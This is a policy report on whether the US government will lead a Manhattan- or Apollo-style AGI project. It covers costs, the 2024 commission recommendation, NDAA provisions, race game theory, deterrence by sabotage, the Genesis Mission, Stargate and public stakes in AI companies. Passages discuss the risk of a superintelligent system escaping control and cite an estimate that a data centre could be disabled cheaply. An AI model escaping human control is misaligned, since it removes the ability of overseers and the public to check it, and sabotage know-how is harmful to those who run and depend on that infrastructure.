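| Covid vaccines | US public health emergency, January 2020 | Operation Warp Speed, May 2020 | First authorisation, December 2020 | 4 | 7 |

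If *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, turns out to be AI's equivalent of the Einstein letter, a 40-month delay would end in October 2027, well within the period Aschenbrenner gives for the start of The Project. The match is loose because the starting point is arbitrary. Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 would have put the decision in March 2026.

The building time is a bigger problem for him. If building started in October 2027 and took 31 months, as it did for the bomb, the government would finish in May 2030, well after 2027, when Lifland and colleagues expect companies to have AI that can replace the best human researchers. Only the vaccine programme moved fast enough, and it did so by paying companies that already had laboratories, factories and, in most cases, a vaccine under development.

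### What 0.4 percent of GDP would buy now

The Manhattan Project also took 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year, the Congressional Research Service calculates, and about 1 percent of federal spending. (It gives that year as 1946, which is odd for a wartime project. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* says 1944.) US output is now a little over $30 trillion a year, so the same share today would be

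0.004 × $30 trillion = $120 billion a year

The four American technology companies that spend most on buildings and equipment expect to spend $720–740 billion on them in 2026. Meta, the smallest spender of the four, will spend more than $120 billion. If only a sixth of the four companies' total went on American AI data centres, it would match the atomic bomb project's share of the economy.

Few people expected this. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) made the same calculation using the GDP of the time and got $80 billion. They described a Manhattan-scale AI effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, and thought it would be effectively beyond the reach of private companies. Ten times Amazon's 2026 spending would be $2.2 trillion, or about 7 percent of US output. Aschenbrenner's prediction that Congress will appropriate trillions is therefore about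 right for a project of that size, but such a project would need some eighteen times Apollo's share of the economy.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, finds that about 80 percent of the project's money paid for the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4 percent for Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked. Aschenbrenner's picture of a few hundred researchers at a secure site resembles Los Alamos. The AI equivalent of the uranium plants is data centres, which companies are already building without being told to.

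So the government has lost its old reason for stepping in, which was that nobody else could pay. But a state that wants control of an industry that already exists doesn't have to find $120 billion a year to build it. It can pass a law and take charge, as Wilson did with the railways.

### The factories of 1940

People who want the state more involved in AI, but don't want it to take over, often prefer another wartime model. In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in Hamiltonian Journal, recent graduate Benson Pham points out that Roosevelt did not nationalise Detroit's car factories. His government placed orders big enough to justify new production lines. It often paid for the factory too, and owned it while a private company ran it. Business executives took senior posts, among them William Knudsen of General Motors and Donald Nelson of the retailer Sears, who chaired the War Production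 Board. Pham credits the board with directing the production of about $185 billion of arms and supplies.

Industry stayed privately owned, but the state directed it. Washington decided what the big manufacturers made and bought nearly all of it. The board made carmakers stop building civilian cars in 1942. When the head of another retailer, Montgomery Ward, defied a government order over a union contract in 1944, soldiers carried him out of his office.

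The bomb project used the same arrangement. Groves persuaded the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium works, despite its managers' doubts. The main difference between making bombs and making tanks was the starting point. In 1940 the government could redirect Detroit's existing assembly lines, engineers and suppliers to make tanks, but no plutonium works existed anywhere.

AI companies today are much more like Detroit's carmakers. They already have the staff and machines, so a government could redirect them with orders and emergency powers sooner than it could build its own laboratory. Pham wants a milder arrangement, a consortium in which companies hold most of the board seats. It would arrange electricity, permits and shared research, and its charter would forbid it from making its own AGI products. He bases this partly on Sematech, a chip research consortium that the Pentagon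 and fourteen American companies funded from the late 1980s, with the companies setting the agenda. Under his plan, the government would help build AGI without deciding what gets built, so the project would not be state-led.

### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy for AI has prevailed over dozens of others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a few months after an advisory commission had urged Congress to fund a Manhattan-style programme. Even a bad analogy can affect what officials do if they believe it.

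The atomic bomb project is in several ways a bad comparison for AI. There was no private bomb industry in 1942, so the Army had no owners to buy out, no customers to disappoint and no rival products to close down. The government was also the only buyer, whereas AI companies sell to businesses and the public around the world. A state that took them over would have to run a global consumer business, which armies have little experience of doing, or shut it down and replace the lost revenue with taxes.

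The Manhattan Project also had a single goal. Martin and Halina observe in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that everyone on the project knew they had succeeded after the first test, whereas researchers can't agree on how they would recognise AGI. A president can order a bomb or a Moon landing and then check whether the project succeeded. Superintelligence would be much harder to specify in a contract, though a narrower goal, such as a model that finds flaws in enemy software, would be easy enough.

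Parts of Martin and Halina's 2019 case are now out of date. They said no AI project was anywhere near Manhattan-scale funding. They also argued that nuclear physicists had worked out the basic science before 1942, while nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. Levin and Maas turned this second point into a forecast. They proposed that extra money does little to speed up a field until it reaches a "runway", when its remaining problems split into engineering tasks that many people can work on at once. For example, the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on nuclear weapons from 1932 and still not had one by 1935.

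In 2020 Levin and Maas doubted that AI had reached the "runway", the stage at which a Manhattan Project-style effort could greatly speed up its development, partly because no laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. Laboratories now raise that much, so by that test investors think AI has reached this stage. Levin and Maas expected governments to recognise it and rapidly expand their efforts, but companies recognised it first.

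Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how they would cause harm. A nuclear weapon does its damage when a president orders its use. Gibbons compares that power with the power of AI company heads to release, more or less alone, a model that other people may later misuse. She quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a capability that anyone can use and improve. If release worries officials most, they can demand a say over it and let companies build the models.

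Martin and Halina prefer to compare AI with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal before governments regulated it. That comparison implies a less dramatic future than The Project does, and it currently fits the evidence better.

### They all looked unlikely beforehand

A defender of Aschenbrenner can answer that the bomb looked impossible too. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". In 1939 Fermi saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb", and Niels Bohr said that building one would mean turning the United States into one huge factory. Bohr later visited Los Alamos and said that the Americans had done just that. In autumn 1942 DuPont still thought it unlikely that plutonium could be mass-produced by 1945. Groves told the company to start designing the plant anyway, one day before Fermi's team produced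 the first chain reaction.

Early budgets were an equally poor guide to later spending. The US government provided $6,000 for uranium research in February 1940, and within three years it had approved $500 million. The absence of an American AI project in late 2026 is therefore not strong evidence that there won't be one in 2028.

But most of these sceptics doubted the physics. Those who doubt The Project question whether officials would choose to direct work that companies are already doing, and Rutherford's mistake is irrelevant to that.

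The list of precedents also leaves out mobilisations that were proposed but never happened. Wellerstein found in 2013 that somebody called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for causes such as cancer, solar power and cybersecurity, and that very few modern projects resemble the original. Energy is the most instructive case. In 1977 President Carter called the response to the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war". Federal spending on energy technology research peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the Manhattan Project's share, and a public corporation for synthetic fuels closed in 1986 after oil prices fell. In 2009 the House of Representatives voted 256 to 172 against a "New Manhattan Project" for energy independence.

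The Congressional Research Service says the difference arose because energy research had several aims that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell on the open market. Both are true of AI. But the threat behind energy research was mainly economic, while the threat behind AI also includes a military rival. This is the best reason to think that AI could become a state-led project, as the bomb did.

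## The 2024 call on Congress to fund a Manhattan-style AI programme

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official American body, cited rivalry with China when it advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reports that this was the top recommendation of the 32 in the commission's annual report. Two years later Congress has not funded such a programme, though it has told the Pentagon to study AGI.

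### What the commission asked for

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's report, set out two specific measures. The first was "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, with money to hire leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress normally votes money a year at a time, so a company that builds something large for the government risks losing its customer halfway through. A multiyear contract moves some of that risk to the government.

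The second was a "DX" rating for AI supplies. DX is the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, and suppliers must put DX orders ahead of all others. If a hospital and a DX-rated AI data centre both needed the next transformer from the same factory, the data centre would get it.

Both measures would help a crash programme, but neither settles who would run the research. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. He noted that Apollo and the original Manhattan Project had also relied on contractors. When Axios asked about the risk of losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had it than China's. That suggests he expected the state to have some claim on the result, but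 the recommendation leaves open who would own the models or decide on their release. A president could satisfy it with a very large cloud contract or a government laboratory, and only the laboratory would clearly be a state-led project.

The goal is also loosely defined. The commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equalled people would meet only the first standard, so anyone writing a contract would need to know which one the government was paying for.

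### Evidence that pointed the other way

Most of the commission's own evidence showed the United States ahead. The commission found that the US and its partners led in advanced chips, and the US led in total compute, cloud services and AI models. It cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 67 percent of the world's cloud market, while China's three largest providers had about 8 percent.

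The chapter shows that China directed more than $150 billion of state-led investment into semiconductors over a decade. But the annual report mentions AGI only where it recommends the American programme, and it gives no evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The chapter also refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, so an AI specialist probably didn't read the draft closely.

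Strangely, the chapter also criticises the kind of state direction it recommends. It lists the inefficiencies of China's "state-directed innovation system" among the country's handicaps. It quotes researchers who found that most Chinese government investment funds for strategic industries disappoint, for reasons including unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and incompetent management. The commission does not explain how an American programme would avoid the same faults.

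Kuiken's argument was better than the report's. He told Axios he had urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that it had pulled ahead. He was treating the programme as insurance, which doesn't require proof that China is racing. DeepSeek's success two months after the report made his argument look stronger. But a country can't afford a Manhattan Project against everything a rival might be hiding, so the argument will convince only someone who already thinks that coming second in AGI would be a disaster.

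Thin evidence may not matter much politically. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States turned out to be ahead, but by then the alarm had helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and helped justify a large military build-up.

### Advice that Congress could ignore

Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The four party leaders in the two chambers each choose three of its twelve members, for terms of about two years. Its *Charter* lets it hold hearings, request information from federal agencies and recommend laws. It cannot start a programme or give the Pentagon orders, and the charter does not oblige Congress to answer or follow its recommendations.

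The commission's charter requires members to know about national security and US–China relations but doesn't require any knowledge of technology. Because its job is to look for security problems in dealings with China, the commission was likely to see AI as a contest with China. Its recommendation is therefore good evidence that the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI had reached official Washington within six months of *Situational Awareness*, but much weaker evidence of what the government would do about it.

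### A committee in place of a project

Kuiken's interview appeared in February 2025, when Congress was mostly occupied with the budget. Congress's biggest argument about AI that year was over whether to stop states from regulating it. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill.

Congress took a more modest step on AGI. On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds proposed that the Pentagon set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to the bill text from the U.S. Congress (2025). The defence authorisation act for 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy, included a very similar committee under the vaguer name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes its members as senior Pentagon leaders.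 The act became law on 18 December 2025. It required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, hold quarterly meetings and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The committee's job is to forecast AI progress, assess what rivals are doing and plan for systems such as AGI.

Other parts of the act deal with AI the Pentagon buys or might soon buy. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a team that will write common standards for testing and buying models, and a task force that will set up isolated computing environments for experiments. A commentary by LawAI, a legal research organisation, also lists physical and cyber security requirements for AI systems the Pentagon buys. These provisions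 give officials some influence over companies that want defence contracts.

In one section, Congress tells the National Security Agency to write guidance for companies on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Espionage was Aschenbrenner's main worry, but he thought only a government project could provide that protection.

The debate over the next year's act was similar. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved its version in June 2026 after arguments about the Iran war and Pentagon purchasing. The committee's summary, *FY27 NDAA*, says the bill would speed up work on quantum computing, hypersonic weapons and autonomous systems, and does not mention AGI. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) that month proposed an "AGI Preparedness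 Initiative" inside the Pentagon's AI office to study AGI's implications for national security and prepare for them, rather than to build it. Congress had still not finished the act in early December.

It is hard to tell from these measures what legislators believe. Someone who votes for a study of AGI may think it is two years away, or may just want an inexpensive way to avoid being caught unprepared. Some members have gone further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted federal agencies to consider "potential nationalization", and their 2025 bill would have made the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the AI security company Gladstone AI, spoke to dozens of congressional offices for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). They wanted to know how much opinion would have to change to reflect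 the prospect of superintelligence, and evidently thought in early 2025 that it still had some way to go.

If Congress waits for the steering committee's report in January 2027 and then acts through the next defence authorisation act, a programme would get its legal authority around December 2027, just inside Aschenbrenner's period for the start of The Project. Congress would still have to vote separately to fund it. Congress could act much faster in an emergency, as it did with Covid relief. A believer in The Project might also point out that the atomic bomb project began with a small committee.

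### An Apollo programme for AI

Some of the commission's critics supported a huge national effort but not one modelled on the Manhattan Project. They included Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Their Lawfare article, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), proposes a public, civilian programme on the scale of Apollo. It would pay for AI education, advisers to help small businesses adopt AI, shared data, safety research and new power stations. It would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China finds a better route to AGI than today's models offer.

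They have two main objections to a secret military project. First, it would make people distrust AI, much as the association with nuclear weapons made them distrust nuclear power, and people don't adopt technology they distrust. Second, America might lose a contest to build power stations and data centres, because China is very good at building huge projects quickly. They also reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence brings victory, because they expect it to be useful in countless fields, with most of the advantage going to the country that applies it best.

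An official who accepted this argument would have little reason to take over the AI companies, because several competing suppliers could spread AI through hospitals, schools and small firms more easily than one classified laboratory. The difficulty is political, since better AI training for small businesses lacks the deadline and the rival that Apollo had. Chessen and Martell also concede that a large national programme might seem unrealistic when the administration is trying to shrink the federal government.

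### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions that supporters of a race to superintelligence usually make. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper argues that if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

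The first danger is war. If American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would have strong reasons to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories. America could try to avoid this in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either.
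- America might keep its progress secret. But a project on this scale would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- China might think it could win. But then the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

America gains little by going first if China can steal the work through spying, but China has more reason to use force if it can't.

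The second danger is losing control of the system. Rivals could keep pace with slow progress, so only a very sudden jump in ability would give one country a decisive lead, and a sudden jump would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. The third danger is that whoever controlled an AI that could defeat any foreign army would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else at home, including Congress and the courts.

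Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. With their illustrative numbers, where higher is better, the outcomes are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **US races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Suppose American leaders think there is a probability *p* that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to them on average, and racing is worth

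2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Holding back is better whenever 10*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above one in nine. On these numbers, America should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race.

The result depends heavily on how much winning the race would be worth. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, America would need to think China more likely than not to hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be the better choice whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is therefore mainly about how much winning would be worth given the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny. He thinks a government project with a good lead could manage those risks, while Katzke and Futerman think the race would use up the lead.

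Katzke and Futerman also show how easily restraint can fail. In their example, America puts the chance that its own superintelligence would escape control at 10 percent, and the chance that China will build one if America doesn't at 20 percent. It regards both outcomes as equally terrible, so it builds. Statements like Helberg's therefore matter even without evidence behind them, because a president who believes that China is already racing will put *p* close to zero, and racing is then the better choice in Katzke and Futerman's own table.

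They propose an agreement with inspections. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would have few links to the rest of the economy, and that arms control has worked under these conditions before. It looks doubtful that these conditions hold in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence sell their best models to the public and train them in commercial data centres. An agreement would oblige Washington to find out what those companies were training and stop some of it. Leaders who took this advice would not start a national project, but they would need much more control over private AI than they have now.

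Two more recent papers develop the same line of thought. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Neither paper resolves the trust dilemma, because neither gives Washington a way to be sure of Beijing's intentions.

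### Sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rival states to interfere with one another's projects. The paper was likely to be noticed in Washington because Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their prediction Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for superintelligence, others would derail it with covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centres. States would know this, so none would make the bid. The three say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

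Harris and Harris give some evidence that sabotage would be easy. In November 2024 they visited a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers. One soldier thought destroying a key component would cost less than $20,000. The site's head of security said the facility, worth about $2 billion, would then take six months to a year to get running again. Cheap additions to the building could stop the simplest version of the attack, so this weakness may not last.

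*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, and a dispute over a training run could turn into a war. A secret, heavily guarded government project would come close to that situation. Katzke and Futerman note that it would also put the best researchers and equipment in fewer places, making a single strike more tempting. The prediction of sabotage is therefore an argument against concentrating AI development at one site, but it doesn't justify leaving the companies alone. A rival who feared superintelligence would have the same reason to attack a private data centre, and its owner would want the government's protection.

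### Plans for a secure project

Harris and Harris treat the risk of sabotage as a reason to prepare. They spent a year asking more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and data-centre executives, how a government-backed superintelligence project could work. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Their proposals include new data centres designed for security from the start, operations to disrupt rival projects abroad, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no single person could use superintelligence unchecked. They leave open whether the government should own the labs, hire them or just offer them incentives.

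Much of Harris and Harris's evidence can't be checked, because the sources are anonymous and long passages are blacked out. The parts about supply chains are easier to assess. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70 percent of the small controller chips that manage servers, and many power components come from China. Harris and Harris say it would take years to move this production to America or its allies. They want the work to begin before any political agreement on a project, since it would be too late afterwards. A government that rushed into a project would have to either use existing data centres it couldn't trust or wait for secure ones to be ready.

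Security requirements would also separate a state project from the commercial AI business. The highest standard discussed keeps a model's weights on a completely isolated network, which would make it very hard to sell that model to millions of customers. If officials insisted on this standard, they would probably have to pay for a separate set of secret models or give up the commercial revenue that currently funds AI.

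Hastings-Woodhouse is more concerned with what a centralised project might do to everyone else. She wants Congress to create a board of technical experts that could approve or block the training of new models. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Urgent warnings would go through something like CRITIC, the system American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Part of the project would develop ways to verify an international agreement, in case the project's leaders decided that racing was too dangerous.

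These features would make a project safer, but some conflict with the reason for having one. A president who had just told the country that it must beat China would not want an independent board that could stop the work. Congress would have to pass a law to give the board that power, and a law rushed through after a shock might well leave the board out. Researchers at Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, lean against the West having just one AGI project, largely because it would give so few people so much power.

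Detailed plans probably make a national project slightly more likely, whatever their authors intend, because a frightened government tends to adopt an existing plan, as Kennedy did with the Moon landing. The warnings about racing could make a project less likely, but only if leaders believe that China would hold back too. Otherwise, officials who take the warnings seriously are more likely to spread the work over several sites, tighten security and keep the companies under contract than to leave AI to the market.

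## The Genesis Mission and the proposals for public ownership of AI companies

A year after the commission asked for a Manhattan Project-like programme to race to AGI, President Trump signed an executive order on 24 November 2025 creating the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme. He called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it resembles the commission's proposal mostly in language. The order, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), does not mention AGI. Its stated purpose is to speed up the use of AI in science.

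In 2026 the idea that the public should own part of the AI companies spread through Washington. It is separate from the Genesis Mission, which concerns who pays for AI. Neither has put the government in charge of the most capable models, and most supporters of public ownership are more interested in AI's profits than in its military uses.

### What the Genesis Mission does

The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, including Los Alamos, have some of the world's largest supercomputers and decades of scientific data. Trump ordered the energy secretary to connect them in a single system, the American Science and Security Platform. A materials scientist might use it to have an AI agent propose new alloys, simulate them on a federal supercomputer and send the best ones to a robotic laboratory for testing. Universities and companies take part through partnership agreements. Darío Gil,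 who used to work in research at IBM, runs the mission as the department's under secretary for science.

Within ten years, Genesis is supposed to make American scientists and engineers twice as productive and their work twice as influential, McKenzie (2025) reports, but there is no agreed way to measure this. In October 2026 the Department of Energy started a research programme on how science works, partly to help with this goal (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science*, 2026).

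The department seems to have roughly met the deadlines set by the order. It had 60 days to send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 scientific challenges, and other agencies then had 30 days to add to it. The department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, day 80 (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). A first working version of the platform was due by day 270, 21 August, if funding allowed. Early in the year Gil's office told FedScoop that it was preparing a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version people can use. In July the department promised the winners of its first awards access to the platform.

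That is quick for a government programme, though a list and a first version are fairly easy to deliver. The Department of Energy chose 278 projects in July, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). It had received more than 5,000 proposals, so about one in 18 succeeded. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. The largest is a $60 million, three-year effort to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

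By October, Genesis had 297 projects. Twelve of the newest share $159 million, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes what they will do. One will build a detailed computer model of an experimental fusion machine, and another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. Nearly all of this work is still to come. After a year, Genesis had a platform and a large set of projects, but it was too early to tell whether it had made science more productive.

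### Whose models it uses

The order calls for training "scientific foundation models", which are large models trained on data from a particular field that researchers can adapt to many tasks within it. A model trained on the RNA database might become the best in the world at predicting RNA structures but be unable to write a paragraph of English. For general tasks such as reading papers, writing code and planning experiments, researchers use advanced models that industry partners supply through the platform, so Genesis does not train frontier models itself.

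The official language can easily mislead people about this. In July the department called the programme's research "AI-enabled", and by October it was calling the programme "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". Only the name had changed, in line with the new federal usage from September.

The Department of Energy could probably train a frontier model. In October 2025 it announced plans for a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, which would be large enough. The department's laboratories also have secure buildings and staff with clearances, so a president who wanted something like The Project could house it there. In August 2026, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page it has since updated, it began taking applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative. The initiative would make Genesis a frontier project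 only if the department used it to fund a general model meant to rival the companies' best.

### Who pays for Genesis

An executive order can't appropriate money, and in seven places this one makes its tasks depend on available funds. *Trump orders 'Genesis Mission' for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025) reports that White House officials pointed to the tax and spending law of July 2025 as the source of funding. That law gave the department $150 million for AI models for science. The department's first call for projects was worth $293 million, which probably includes most of the awards above.

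The largest estimate of the Genesis Mission's funding is $5 billion, which includes contributions from several agencies (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Even if the government spent all of it in one year, that would be about 4 percent of the sum that would match the Manhattan Project's share of the economy today, and less than 1 percent of what the four biggest technology companies are spending on buildings and equipment in 2026.

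Some of the money may not be new either. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Any diversion would matter because the department's Office of Science has only about $8 billion a year for everything from particle physics to genomics. The administration had already cut billions of dollars from other federal research when it launched Genesis and compared it to Apollo. If the reports are right, Genesis is partly a new label for science the government was already funding, whereas the atomic bomb project and Apollo both received large amounts of new money.

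In October 2026, eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission, about eight times the $293 million in the Department of Energy's first call for projects. The total includes $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from the chipmaker AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The comparison overstates what the companies are spending, because a credit costs the company less than its face value, and even less if nobody uses it. The companies also benefit because scientists at national laboratories get used to their products. Still, the commitments show that the department depends on the companies, which are giving it tools and computing credits, whereas in the 1940s the Army paid DuPont to build its plutonium works.

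Gil told Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the mission will last only if Congress appropriates more money for science and writes Genesis into law with support from both parties. Until Genesis is law, the next president can end it by signing an order.

### Stargate, announced at the White House and paid for elsewhere

Stargate is much larger than Genesis, and people sometimes mistake it for a government project. Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank beside him. Their companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion and a site in Abilene, Texas.

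None of that was to come from the US government. The first investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that was the only state-backed investor among them. Elon Musk quickly claimed that the companies didn't have the money, which Altman denied. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. This can greatly help a company waiting years for a grid connection, but it gave federal officials no say over which models OpenAI would train in the data centres.

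The government chose the goals of the Genesis Mission but relies on companies for much of what the programme needs. Companies chose the goal of Stargate, the larger programme, and got a president to announce it. Stargate should not be counted as evidence of a national AI project, because a White House announcement does not commit public money.

### How the government got a tenth of Intel

The administration has been much more willing to take ownership stakes in companies. Its best-known stake is in Intel, which was due to receive grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. In August 2025 the government converted $8.9 billion of promised support into 9.9 percent of the company's shares. The grants had not originally required Intel to give up any ownership.

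Papers from a shareholder lawsuit show how the deal came about. According to material prepared for Intel's board, quoted by Primack (2026) in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also told that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of a friend in the administration. This account comes from Intel's own papers, but it may be incomplete because the full notes of the board's meetings are still sealed at Intel's request.

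The deal gave the government far less control over Intel than it had before it paid, when it was holding money the company needed. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a fixed price, but it can use them only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrants protect Washington's interest in keeping the factories under Intel's ownership, but Intel's managers still decide nearly everything else.

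CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (December 2026) describes holdings that range from small mining firms to Intel. Nvidia may be next, since Trump has mused publicly about taking a stake and senior officials have said people should take him seriously. But he has not proposed it to the company, and no size, price or timetable is public, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Most American AI companies use Nvidia's chips, so a stake would give the government part ownership of a central supplier to the industry, but it would not make the government the owner of a frontier model.

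### Altman, Sanders and Trump

OpenAI was the first AI company to propose that the public own part of the AI companies. Altman privately promoted the idea to administration officials for about a year. In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a "Public Wealth Fund".

In early June Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, proposed a much larger transfer. Under his plan the top AI companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax, in shares, into a fund that would distribute its gains to the public. Altman visited Sanders and leaders of both parties that same week.

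Trump then joined in, which surprised technology executives. On 5 June he told reporters on Air Force One that there were ideas under which "pieces could be given to the American public", according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*. He added that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, noted how unusual the alliance was. But Trump and Sanders want very different things. Trump was talking about voluntary stakes, and industry supporters of the idea had 1 to 5 percent in mind.

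Members of Trump's cabinet disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them to fund Trump Accounts, savings accounts for children that the 2025 tax law created. Semafor reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned pool of investments. The administration had given up on a general sovereign wealth fund the year before, partly because of worries about the national debt.

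| Proposal | Share of each company | How the public would get it | Where the benefit would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 5 percent, according to a July report | Companies hand it over | A public fund |
| Sanders | A one-time 50 percent tax, paid in shares | An act of Congress | A fund that pays out to the public |
| Trump | 1 to 5 percent under discussion | Voluntary deals | "The American public" |
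| Bessent | Not settled | Not settled | Children's savings accounts |
| Lutnick | Not settled | Not settled | A type of sovereign wealth fund |

Altman's figure comes from a Financial Times story summarised by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government to own a stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. A government that owned part of a company would lose money if the company failed, so it would have a reason to help.

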